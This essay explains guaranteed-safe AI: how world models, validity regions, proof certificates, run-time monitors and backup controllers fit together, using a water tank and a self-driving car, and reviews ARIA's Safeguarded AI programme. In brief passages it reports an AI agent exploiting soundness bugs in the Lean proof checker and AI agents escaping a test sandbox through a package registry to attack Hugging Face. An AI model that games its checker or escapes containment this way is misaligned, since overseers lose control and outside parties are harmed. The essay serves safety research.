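# Machine-checkable domain-of-validity statements for world models in guaranteed-safe AI

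## Safety proofs that hold only relative to a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a proof that it will not cause a specified kind of harm, or a proven numerical bound on the risk that it will. Tests can uncover failures, but passing them doesn't establish what the system does on untested inputs, whereas a proof can cover all inputs. However, a proof is about mathematical objects, so it applies to harm in the real world only through a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Such a model is accurate only under some conditions, such as below a certain temperature or for a certain length of time. Can engineers write those conditions as a formal statement that a machine can check? And what does the safety proof still guarantee once the system has left them?

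*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. World models are widely seen as a hard part of the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models as a research direction and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

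The example of a water tank 2 metres deep shows how the parts fit together. The tank starts the day at a level of at most 1.85 metres. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and opens the inlet valve if the level is at most 1.85 metres; otherwise it shuts the valve. The world model consists of three assumptions: an open valve raises the level by at most 0.10 metres in a minute, the level does not rise while the valve is shut, and the chance that the valve starts to stick in any given minute is at most one in a million. Under the specification, the probability that the tank overflows during a day of 1,440 minutes must be at most 0.002.

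The verifier's proof is short. While the valve works, the water never rises above 1.95 metres, because it gains at most 0.10 metres from a level of 1.85 or below, and the valve is shut above 1.85. An overflow therefore requires the valve to stick, and the probability of that is at most 1,440 × 0.000001 = 0.00144, which is below 0.002.

This proof shows that if the world behaves as the model describes, the probability of harm is at most p, here 0.00144. If a plumber fitted a wider inlet pipe, the tank could overflow every day and the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability (relative to the model) cannot exceed, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some weaker guarantees, such as estimates that converge on the right answer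 as computing time grows.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a safety proof for a neural network that steers a power grid may take an enormous search, and the plan is to leave that search to AI systems that nobody has to trust. This is possible because the search produces a certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted program, the checker, can check. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a programme of the British research agency ARIA, takes this idea from certifying algorithms, which output an answer along with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. For the tank, the certificate could be the single number 1.95. Regardless of who or what produced the number, the checker confirms that 1.85 + 0.10 ≤ 1.95, that the controller keeps the valve shut between 1.85 and 1.95, that 1.95 is below the rim, and that the sum over 1,440 minutes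 is under 0.002.

The idea predates the current interest in AI. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, an untrusted supplier of a program also provides a proof that the program meets the customer's safety policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies this to single actions. An AI agent attaches a short cryptographic certificate to an action it proposes, and the checker verifies the certificate without rerunning the agent's computation.

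Both proof search and proof checking have limits. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that the search may fail, that there is no rule for when to give up, and that some safe programs have no proof in a given logical theory. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, which is reassuring, but that code can still be wrong. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed four soundness bugs, which are flaws that let the software accept something that is not a proof. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a plain falsehood in two separate ways. An AI strong enough to find hard proofs may well be strong enough to find holes in the checker, so a second, independent checker seems worthwhile.

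Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish: the checker is sound, the logic is consistent, the formal definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. A flawless checker guarantees only the first. Mathematical proofs also depend on conditions like the first three, but the fourth applies only to proofs about the world.

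### The region in which the model holds

The validity region, written V, is the set of states, actions and conditions in which the world model is claimed to be accurate. A validity statement formally specifies V and the model's claimed accuracy inside it.

Simulation builders have long worked with a similar idea. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), on testing automated driving, uses "validity domain" for the conditions under which a simulation model meets some measure of validity to a certain extent, and adds that a model can only be sufficiently valid for a given application. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) gives the example of a physical model that assumes linear behaviour within a limited range of forces or temperatures, but notes that users sometimes have no clear record of such limits.

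For the tank, one can write the region out:

V = { (h, u, t, P, w) : 0.2 ≤ h ≤ 2, u ∈ {0, 1}, 0 ≤ t < 1440, 2 ≤ P ≤ 4, w = 0 }

The water level h, in metres, is a state; below 0.2 the sensor is out of the water. The valve command u is an action, either 1 (fully open) or 0 (fully shut). There are no intermediate settings because nobody measured the flow through a half-open valve. The time t is the number of minutes since a technician last serviced the valve, which matters because the failure rate of one in a million comes from freshly serviced valves. P, the pressure in the supply pipe in bar, is a parameter the controller cannot influence. The variable w is water that anyone else adds, for instance with a garden hose, so w = 0 restricts what other agents do.

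The other half of the validity statement concerns accuracy. Write h′ for the level one minute later. Whenever (h, u, t, P, w) lies in V and the valve is not stuck,

h + 0.07u − 0.05 ≤ h′ ≤ h + 0.10u,

and the valve starts to stick with probability at most 10⁻⁶ per minute. The 0.07 is the least that an open valve lets in at 2 bar, and the 0.05 is the most that the users draw.

The validity statement must specifically include that the water does not rise while the valve is shut, because the safety proof relies on that fact. If the statement said only that the predicted level is accurate to within 1 centimetre per minute, the water could rise 1 centimetre every minute with the valve shut. That adds up to 14.4 metres in a day, so the proof would fail for a 2-metre tank.

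Restrictions on other agents are more of a problem on a road than for a tank. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, simulated a car that decides whether to change lanes by predicting where the other cars will be. It uses the formula x(t) = ½at² + vt + x₀, or a simpler version without the acceleration term, and both are accurate only while the other cars keep their lanes. They used the indicator light of a car ahead as a sign of whether this condition held. The simulated car changed lanes when the light was off and stayed where it was when the light was blinking. A third model covers both cases by simulating every car's lane changes, but it takes more computation. A camera can detect a blinking light, but drivers also change lanes without signalling, so the condition the software checks is weaker than the one the two simpler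 models need.

In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues describe a validity frame as the set of contexts in which a model can replace the system for questions about chosen properties. They complain that the literature has no precise and general definition. Their own formal definition has eight components, including the model's structure, the outside factors that influence it, validation activities and the specification of the simulator. Much of that is useful documentation, but a verifier could not evaluate it as it can evaluate the formula for V.

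### What the model can absorb

Some conditions can move from V into the model. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so anything that holds for all the model's behaviours also holds for the real system. The tank model is already an over-approximation, since the real inflow at 3 bar has a single value and the model allows any value from 0.07 to 0.10. Widening this range makes the model valid over a larger region. Flow through an opening grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so a model that allows an inflow of up to 0.14 metres a minute covers pressures up to about 7.8 bar instead of 4, and the proof still holds, because 1.85 + 0.14 = 1.99. But widening the range too far can make the proof fail for systems that are in fact safe. With 0.16 the total is 2.01, and the proof fails even for a tank whose supply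 never goes above 4 bar.

For the users' demand, the model gives only bounds, 0 and 0.05 metres a minute, and attaches no probabilities to the values in between. This kind of uncertainty, a set of possibilities without probabilities, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The verifier has to check the specification for every possibility in the set. Suppose a modeller instead treated each minute's draw as an independent random number between 0 and 0.05. A day without any draw would become practically impossible, and a proof could rely on some 36 metres of water leaving the tank between one midnight and the next. That proof would fail if the household went on holiday and drew no water. Dalrymple also gives a more general reason for keeping such sets, which is that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, nor even a natural way to define a uniform one. In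 the formal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, which can represent both the users' demand and a failure rate known only to be "at most one in a million". They suggest using such sets for people too, because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable.

Neither device removes every assumption from V. If the model allowed strangers to raise the level by up to 0.05 metres a minute, the level could rise all day with the valve shut, and the verifier would reject every way of operating the valve. The modeller has to assume that nobody adds water with a hose, and that assumption belongs in V.

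### Three claims in the word "valid"

An engineer who says the tank model is valid may mean that the tank's current state lies in V, that it will stay in V for the rest of the day, or that the model is accurate inside V. The safety proof applies to the real tank only if all three are true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Checking whether the present state lies in V requires measurement. The level sensor, the technician's log and a pressure gauge cover most of the conditions, but only within their errors. For example, a reading of 3.9 bar from a gauge accurate to 0.2 bar does not establish that P ≤ 4. The garden hose condition, w = 0, is easy to write as a formula, but there may be no instrument to check it, so it could become false without anyone noticing.

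Measurements cannot show what the system will do, so the claim that it will stay in V requires a proof. This is easy for the water level as long as the valve works. An open valve adds at least 0.07 metres a minute and users take at most 0.05, so a low tank fills, while a shut valve stops a full tank from rising. Each minute starts inside V, where the model holds, so the same argument applies to the next minute. The world model has no equation for the town's water main, however, so it cannot be used to prove that the pressure P will stay under 4 bar. Someone has to extend the model, fit a pressure limiter, or watch the gauge and accept that the alarm comes only at the exit, the first moment at which the real system leaves V. The lane-change models have the same gap. A measurement can establish that the indicator is off now, but the prediction holds only if the other car keeps its lane until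 the manoeuvre is over.

Checking that the model is accurate inside V takes experiments, such as opening the valve at 2, 3 and 4 bar and timing the rise. Kang and Kim illustrate the danger of an inaccurate model with an incident of July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests of that environment treated its package registry only as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof about the modelled registry would have been valid and the escape would still have happened. Checking the present state against V would not have helped either if the designers had based V on the same model of the registry.

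In *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Biglari, Denil and Gomes describe a validity frame as a program that takes the current conditions and returns either true or false, or a degree of trust based on the distance to the experiments that validated the model. During operation, it checks whether the present state lies in the region where the model is valid, but it proves nothing about future states. It supports the model's accuracy only as far as those experiments do, and in the paper's example, a car suspension, the laboratory experiments are hypothetical. The example also contains two regions that are easy to confuse. The simulation model covers all the speeds considered, up to 70 metres per second, but the spring stiffness that the software picks for a calm driver suits only speeds below 45. A faster driver triggers a switch to a stiffer spring, although the model is as accurate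 as before. Biglari and colleagues want to turn validity frames into software contracts with explicit assumptions and guarantees, which would bring them close to a validity statement that a verifier can use, but they leave the full formalisation to future work.

Experiments rarely establish with certainty that a model is correct, and the remaining risk of model error can exceed the proven bound. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system that is provably safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, with ε = 0.00001 and n = 1,440, this lower bound is about 0.986, so model error could account for up to 1.4 percentage points of risk, ten times the 0.00144 in the proof. To support that ε with 95 percent confidence, someone would have to watch the tank for about 300,000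 independent minutes, or 208 days, all inside V, without seeing the level behave in a way the model rules out.

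## What ARIA's programme and the guaranteed-safe AI paper ask of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model's designers to represent the "domain of applicability", or validity region V, of each piece of the model. They also want someone to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts while the system runs. The paper covers this in only three sentences, which don't specify what language to write V in or what a verifier should do with it.

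Under the same paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, however, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its surroundings that matter to the specification. For the tank, that would include the garden hose and the plumber with the wider pipe, so no way of operating the valve would pass verification. The two requirements are compatible only if V may exclude some of those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to accept something like this when they answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

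Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that undermines its own assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million test miles without a human having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same operating conditions. But human drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate may then no longer hold even though the car hasn't changed. They use this example against safety claims that rest on testing alone, but it applies equally to a model of human drivers that engineers fitted before the cars went on sale.

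### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The tank examples are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old logs of levels and valve commands |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next minute's level |
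| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote | A network that proposes equations for the tank and rates the engineer's own equations as plausible |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for inflow, demand and valve failure that an expert has checked line by line |
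| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The same equations, with a proof that they follow from the physics of water and valves |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | "The controller never opens the valve when the sensor reads above 1.85" |

At levels 0 and 1, nobody can tell by inspecting the model where it stops being accurate. A neural network trained on pressures between 2 and 4 bar will also return a number for 9 bar. At level 5 the guarantee covers every world, so there is no domain of validity to state. But level 5 has no world model, so a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can establish that the controller shuts the valve at high readings, but not that the outside of the tank stays dry. A validity statement is therefore most useful at levels 2 to 4, which Dalrymple chose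 as the target for the machine-learning part of ARIA's programme. Even level 4 needs one, because physical theories are accurate only in certain domains.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the domain of applicability to be described most clearly for models that engineers write by hand, such as those for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They place such models at level 4 or 5, but level 3 seems to fit their definitions better, because most engineers don't derive their equations from fundamental physics.

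Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand, so a machine would have to learn or generate them. Many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations, so the model would give no warning where one matters most. In theory, Bayesian induction solves this by keeping a probability distribution over many candidate models, whose predictions differ where the data are uninformative. Exact Bayesian induction usually takes too much computation, although Dalrymple and colleagues are hopeful about approximations. V is therefore likely to be hardest to write for systems whose models have to be learned. A single AI system can also use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

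### A self-driving car outside its modelled scenarios

One of the paper's examples does describe what should happen when a system leaves its domain of validity. In it, a self-driving system satisfies a full specification in a given set of scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else.

The full specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. A rule can be a bound on a probability, a cost function or a statement in temporal logic, which is a formal language for claims such as "the car never enters a junction on red". The world model consists of the scenarios, each of which contains formal models of the car's other components, nearby road users and objects, the road layout, the time of day, the weather, and people's preferences. Experts write some of these models, and others come from data.

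The scenarios describe the car's operational design domain, the conditions for which its designers built it. Programs called run-time monitors check during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold and whether the car has left this domain. If the assumptions fail, the system should "predictively take backup action". A backup system has its own, less demanding specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup.

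Some invented numbers show why the word "predictively" is there. Suppose the main model covers only dry roads, on which the brakes slow the car by at least 7 metres per second squared. The backup system's single task is to stop before hitting anything. Its model also covers wet roads, so it assumes only 3 metres per second squared. The car can see 100 metres ahead and is travelling at 30 metres per second. Its stopping distance, ignoring reaction time, is v²/2a:

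- on the main model's assumption, 900/14 ≈ 64 metres
- on the backup model's assumption, 900/6 = 150 metres

The car is safe on a dry road, but when it starts to rain, the backup system takes over and may be unable to stop the car within the 100 metres it can see. The core specification holds only if the car is travelling at no more than √(2 × 3 × 100) ≈ 24 metres per second when the backup system takes over. Either the main controller must never exceed that speed, even on a dry road, or the monitor must act about a second before the rain starts, so that the car can slow down while the road is still dry. A guarantee for conditions outside V therefore restricts what the system may do inside V.

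The backup model has a validity region too. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car at only 1 metre per second squared, neither its proof nor the main model's applies. Designers could add another backup that assumes still less, but they have to stop at some point, and the car has no proof outside the last backup's validity region.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has successfully verified it again. Each proof then has to cover a shorter period, in which the surroundings have less time to change. The tank's validity region already has such a limit, 1,440 minutes after a service. But repeating the proof every midnight with the same model would not account for any changes the plumber made in the afternoon, so someone also has to check that the model still describes the tank.

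### The precondition of a certificate

ARIA's programme needed something more definite than a paper about a whole family of approaches. In version 1.1 of his thesis, Dalrymple describes the kind of statement that a certificate should typically establish. If a precondition A is true of a system's state x at time t₀, then the probability that a postcondition B is true at time t₁ lies within a stated range. In symbols, for every trajectory x that the model allows,

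A(x(t₀)) ⇒ p₁ ≤ Pr[B(x(t₁))] ≤ p₂.

For the tank, t₀ is midnight and t₁ is 1,440 minutes later. A is "the level is at most 1.85 metres and the valve works", B is "the tank has overflowed at some point since t₀", and the range runs from 0 to 0.00144.

A validity statement could be part of A. The engineer would add to A that the pressure is between 2 and 4 bar, that a technician has just serviced the valve and that nobody is adding water. The checker would then confirm that the bound follows from A and the model, and at midnight another program could compare most of A with the instruments. If A were false, the certificate would rightly give no guarantee.

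A describes only the moment t₀, but the pressure could be 3 bar at midnight and 10 bar by morning. The engineer could build constant pressure into the model as an assumption, but then the condition would be missing from A, and a monitor that reads A would not check it. It is better to replace the day's certificate with 1,440 one-minute certificates and read the gauge before each one. The total bound is still 0.00144, and a rise in pressure can go unnoticed for at most a minute.

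The call for proposals that ARIA issued in April 2024 for the theory strand of Dalrymple's programme allows a more general form. Certificates could establish combinations of linear inequalities between probabilities of predicates at different times. One such inequality is

Pr[overflow by t₁] ≤ 0.00144 + Pr[pressure out of range by t₁].

This has an explicit term for the exit. The tank model cannot give that term a value because it has no equation for the water main, but the gap is at least visible in the certificate.

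None of these forms of A can include a claim about the model's accuracy, because a checker evaluates a certificate only against the model. Dalrymple therefore wants a modelling language that people can read and teams of people to audit the models, which are the "root of trust" for the whole certification.

One of his example specifications places a further requirement on V, because it limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To evaluate this, the verifier needs a model that is accurate both when the AI acts and when it does nothing. With the tank, doing nothing could mean leaving the valve shut all day. Users draw up to 0.05 metres a minute, so a level of 1.85 metres could fall to 0.2, the lower edge of V, in 33 minutes. The comparison would then depend on the remaining 1,407 minutes of the day, for which nobody claims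 that the model is accurate. No run-time monitor would detect this, because the real tank's level never falls that low.

### Monitors and the backup policy

Dalrymple's plan includes monitoring whether incoming data fit the model of the environment, and especially the propositions about it stated in a safety proof. Monitoring only those propositions is a smaller task than monitoring the whole model. The overflow proof relies on the maximum inflow of 0.10 metres a minute, but not on the claim that users draw at most 0.05. If they draw 0.06 one morning, the model is wrong but the proof still holds. A monitor for the whole model would then raise an alarm that a monitor for the proof's propositions would correctly avoid.

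The plan also includes a backup policy, which takes over when verification of the high-performance policy fails. The backup performs its task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The switch requires a fast version of the verifier to run during operation. Dalrymple sees this as particularly useful where checking every possible case in advance would take exponential computation.

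The call for proposals describes how such a backup controller could be certified as safe throughout a neighbourhood of states around the system. The neighbourhood must contain every state the advanced AI's policy could reach within a short time. Dalrymple points to the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, a design in which a simpler controller can replace an unverified one. Suppose an untrusted AI operates the tank's valve, a program checks it once a minute, and the backup controller shuts the valve. The AI may open the valve at a level of 1.90, because the water can reach at most 2.00 before the backup can act, but not at 1.95, because the water could then reach 2.05.

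Those reachable states come from the world model, so this check cannot detect that the model is wrong. At a pressure of 10 bar, an open valve raises the level by about 0.16 metres a minute. The run-time verifier still adds 0.10 to 1.85 and approves, and the tank overflows at about 2.01. Because verification never failed, the backup policy was never called. Comparing data with the model could have prevented this. If the valve had been open earlier in the day at a level of 1.20, a rise of 0.16 in one minute would have exposed the error well before the tank was full. Dalrymple includes both checks in his thesis, but he ties the backup policy only to failed verification. In the self-driving example, the design-domain monitors trigger the backup, which seems better.

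Dalrymple also planned to start with applications in which validity is comparatively easy to judge. An early application should rest on a solid scientific consensus, permit sufficiently detailed measurements, and not be too sensitive to initial conditions. Balancing an electricity grid is one of his candidates. This is a sensible way to start, but success would be weak evidence about systems that nobody understands or can measure well.

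### Is there a syntax for validity regions?

The theory strand was meant to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. The April 2024 call for Dalrymple's programme contains a long list of desired features. It covers model types from differential equations to large language models, three kinds of uncertainty, ways to combine models, and version control. It has no item for a validity region, although several items come close:

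- **Regimes.** A model could have alternative "modes", "phases" or "regimes" with specified transitions between them. The tank could have a normal regime and another, for pressures above 4 bar, in which anything may happen. If the transition comes without a probability, the verifier must allow for it in the first minute, and the proof fails. To attach a probability, someone needs data on the water main.
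- **Relations between models.** The language could express that one model contains all the behaviour of another, or stays within a certain distance of it. This is a checkable claim of accuracy, but it compares the tank model with a more detailed model and not with the tank.
- **Partiality.** A model could leave some outcomes undefined.
- **Switching controllers.** The language could represent a controller that hands over to another under certain conditions, as in simplex architectures.

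An engineer could probably put together a validity statement from these parts, but they don't include a label that separates the conditions for the model's accuracy from other preconditions. Without that label, a machine that checks only whether A is true cannot distinguish two cases. If the tank starts the day at 1.90 metres, the precondition "at most 1.85" is false, but the model is still accurate and the verifier can use it to search for a new proof. If the pressure is 10 bar, the model is no longer accurate, so a new proof from it would be useless.

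ARIA later funded 22 theory projects for Dalrymple's programme, which were intended to jointly produce a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages. None of the project titles mentions validity or applicability, though titles are weak evidence of what the papers cover. Some projects are at least close to the subject, such as Matteo Capucci's "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages" and Fernando Rosas's project on world models at several scales of abstraction. In August 2026, ARIA's programme page listed 15 of the projects as active and 7 as closed, and still described the joint definition as yet to be produced.

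The successor to Dalrymple's thesis, version 2.0 of May 2026 by Nora Ammann, has no syntax for validity regions either. Its reading list includes an April 2026 paper on assume-guarantee reasoning by Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who leads another of the theory projects. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that holds as long as its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption. Such an assumption could serve much of the purpose of V. The call, both versions of the thesis and the project titles therefore contain no explicit syntax for validity regions, but the projects' own papers may well contain one.

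### The programme in 2026

The programme has changed a good deal since the first thesis. In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single organisation to run the machine-learning area of Dalrymple's programme, with a grant of £18 million, but it stopped the selection before choosing anyone. Dalrymple explained why in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded.

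Ammann reports that the £18 million went to the tooling area, which builds languages, proof infrastructure and interfaces for people. Her second reason for the change of course is that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme, which ARIA backs with £59 million in total, now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in 2027.

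The cancelled area would have covered training both the AI systems that help write world models and the backup policies. Monitoring remains in the tooling area, where Ammann describes it as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection that checks whether observations are consistent with the model. The backup controller remains among the possible applications to physical systems, where it would operate alongside a main controller and a run-time monitor, and the certificate would cover the combined behaviour of all three.

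Certifying the three together is stricter than certifying each separately. In the self-driving example, the main controller is safe on dry roads at 30 metres per second, and the backup can stop the car on wet roads from 24 metres per second or less. Each has a correct proof, but the combination fails if it starts to rain while the car is travelling at 30. A proof about the combination has to include the moment of the switch, how late the monitor might be, and the car's state when the backup takes over. It therefore needs a model that extends at least slightly beyond the main model's region.

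In Ammann's planned infrastructure, AI agents would store models and proofs in a shared database that can reject entries without a proof. Any theorem in the database would be true if the proof checker is sound and the axioms hold. Nobody can prove that the tank model is accurate between 2 and 4 bar, so a validity statement claiming this would presumably have to be entered as an axiom. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples.

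The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects. She cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Under Dalrymple's programme, ARIA is currently calling for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do. In an example about translating code between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues treat the threat model and the constraints on a program's inputs as the world model.

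Software is easier to model than a water tank because a programming language can be defined exactly in mathematics, without measurements. But the definition assumes that the hardware works as specified, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. ARIA asks for the assumptions to be stated clearly, but not in a formal language that a machine can check. It also has a separate team attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds within the threat model, the proof, the specification or the checker is faulty. If it succeeds by a route that the threat model excludes, the threat model was too narrow, though the proof may be flawless. ARIA is funding eight such projects under Dalrymple's programme, with targets that range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

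## What a proof says about a state outside the region

Anyone who writes V in a formal language also has to decide what a safety claim means once the system leaves V. Verification researchers have several conventions for this, and a system can pass under one and fail under another with the same model, V and permitted risk.

An invented ten-step system shows how much the choice matters. According to the world model, at each step inside V the system causes harm with probability 0.001, leaves V with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays inside V. Harm ends the run, and the model makes no predictions after the system leaves V. The specification allows up to a 5% probability of harm over the ten steps.

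The system gets through k steps without harm or exit with probability 0.989ᵏ. The probability of harm before exit is therefore

0.001 × (1 + 0.989 + … + 0.989⁹) = 0.001 × (1 − 0.989¹⁰) / 0.011 ≈ 0.0095,

or 0.95%. Exit is ten times as likely as harm at every step, so its total probability is about 9.5%. Together they make 10.5%, and the other 89.5% of runs stay inside V to the end. The permitted 5% lies between 0.95% and 10.5%, so the verdict depends entirely on how the language treats the exits.

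| Treatment of states outside V | Probability of harm in the proof | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assumes V | 0.95% | Certified |
| The proof has to establish V | None, because exit is possible | Refused |
| Anything may happen outside V ("havoc") | Up to 10.5% | Refused |
| An exit counts as harm | 10.5% | Refused |
| The model returns a default value | 0.95% to 10.5%, depending on the default | Depends on the default |
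| The result is undefined | Somewhere from 0.95% to 10.5% | Refused |

### Assuming V and asserting V

Program verifiers have two commands, `assume` and `assert`, that correspond to the first two rows. Both are defined using the weakest precondition, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s. For a command C and a condition Q, wp(C, Q) is the least demanding condition on the state before C that guarantees Q afterwards. Suppose C is "leave the tank's valve open for a minute" and Q is "the level is at most 2 metres". The water rises by at most 0.10 metres in that minute, so wp(C, Q) is "the level is at most 1.90 metres". For a longer program, the verifier works backwards from the last command to the first and checks that the starting state satisfies the result.

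The two commands leave the state unchanged and differ only in their preconditions:

wp(assume V, Q) = V ⇒ Q

wp(assert V, Q) = V ∧ Q

Let V be "the pressure is at most 4 bar" and Q "the level is at most 1.90 metres". At 10 bar and 1.99 metres, V ∧ Q is false, but V ⇒ Q is vacuously true because its premise is false. The two formulas agree inside V, so the choice between them matters only when the system leaves V. With `assume`, the verifier ignores states outside V, while with `assert` it must prove that the system cannot be in one when it reaches the command. Engineers can prove this for some robots, but the ten-step system fails the check, and would fail even if the probability of exit were one in a billion.

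"The probability of harm before exit is at most 5%" is true of the ten-step system, and it is useful if another proof or a monitor deals with the exits. But someone could misread the certificate as "the probability of harm is at most 5%".

ARIA's certificates are meant to bound probabilities, for which true-or-false conditions are too coarse. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023), which Dalrymple lists among his references, extends both commands to probabilities in a language called HeyVL. The weakest precondition becomes a weakest preexpectation, which gives, for each starting state, the expected value of some quantity when the program ends. If a program sets y to x or to x + 1 on the toss of a fair coin, the weakest preexpectation of y is x + ½. The expected value is a probability when the quantity is 1 if an event happens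 and 0 if it doesn't. HeyVL uses infinity for "entirely true" and 0 for "entirely false".

Each command has one version for lower bounds and another for upper bounds. If the ten-step program has the appropriate command at each exit, the definitions give these values:

| Claim to prove | Value if V is an assumption | Value if V is an assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has probability at most 5% | 0.95%: passes | Infinite: fails |
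| No harm has probability at least 95% | Infinite: passes | 89.5%: fails |

The value in the second row is infinite because the lower-bound version of `assume` has the value infinity outside V, and the system has a 9.5% chance of exiting V. Every lower bound then holds, including "no harm has probability at least 200%". That claim would hold even for a system that causes harm in every run that stays inside V, as long as some other runs exit. An engineer can prevent this by placing `assert 1` before the assumption, which caps the value at 1. The result is then 99.0%, the probability that the system either exits V or finishes without harm.

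An engineer can also easily pick the wrong version. In a proof of an upper bound, the lower-bound `assert` has the value 0 outside V, so an exit counts as no harm. An engineer who writes "assert" would expect the opposite. Schröer and colleagues deliberately use this effect to prove an upper bound on the probability that a program finishes. They mark an endless loop with an `assert` of "false", and the loop correctly adds nothing to the bound. If the bound were on the probability of harm instead, the same command would certify the ten-step system at 0.95%.

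The current tool for HeyVL guards against a related mistake. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes "semantic guardrails" that warn users when a proof rule doesn't fit the kind of bound they want, so that a successful proof would mean nothing. A language for validity statements would need similar warnings for assumptions about V. Caesar can also remove assertions, assumptions or assignments from a program to search for smaller versions that still verify. If a safety claim still verified after everything the controller does had been removed, the engineer would know that the assumptions had made the claim vacuous.

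### Counting exits as harm

A more cautious approach is to assume the system can do anything once it is outside V. The usual command for this is `havoc`. According to *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025), `havoc x` discards the value of x, considers every possible new value, and takes the lowest result. For a lower bound on "no harm", the lowest result is the worst case. If the program applies `havoc` to the whole state at each exit, every exit counts as harm, and the ten-step system fails with 10.5%.

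Engineers can get the same number by redirecting every exit to an absorbing state, which the model never leaves, and labelling that state as harm. Some reinforcement learning researchers treat unfamiliar states this way.

Both methods rest on one inequality:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm before exit) + P(exit)

To derive the bound, we split the runs that end in harm into two groups: those in which the harm comes before any exit, and those in which the system exits first. Every run in the second group contains an exit, so that group's probability is at most P(exit). Adding the probability of the first group gives the bound. The argument does not depend on what happens outside V, so the bound holds even if nobody knows anything about those states.

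It does, however, require the model to be accurate up to and including the exit, because the left side is about the real system, while the verifier calculates both terms on the right from the model. Every step up to the exit starts inside V, so the model only needs to be accurate for steps that start there, including the probability that such a step ends outside. The tank model doesn't meet this condition because it cannot predict the water pressure. If the real ten-step system exited with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.01, the sum would be about 19%, and the proof of 10.5% would still be valid for the model but useless for the real system.

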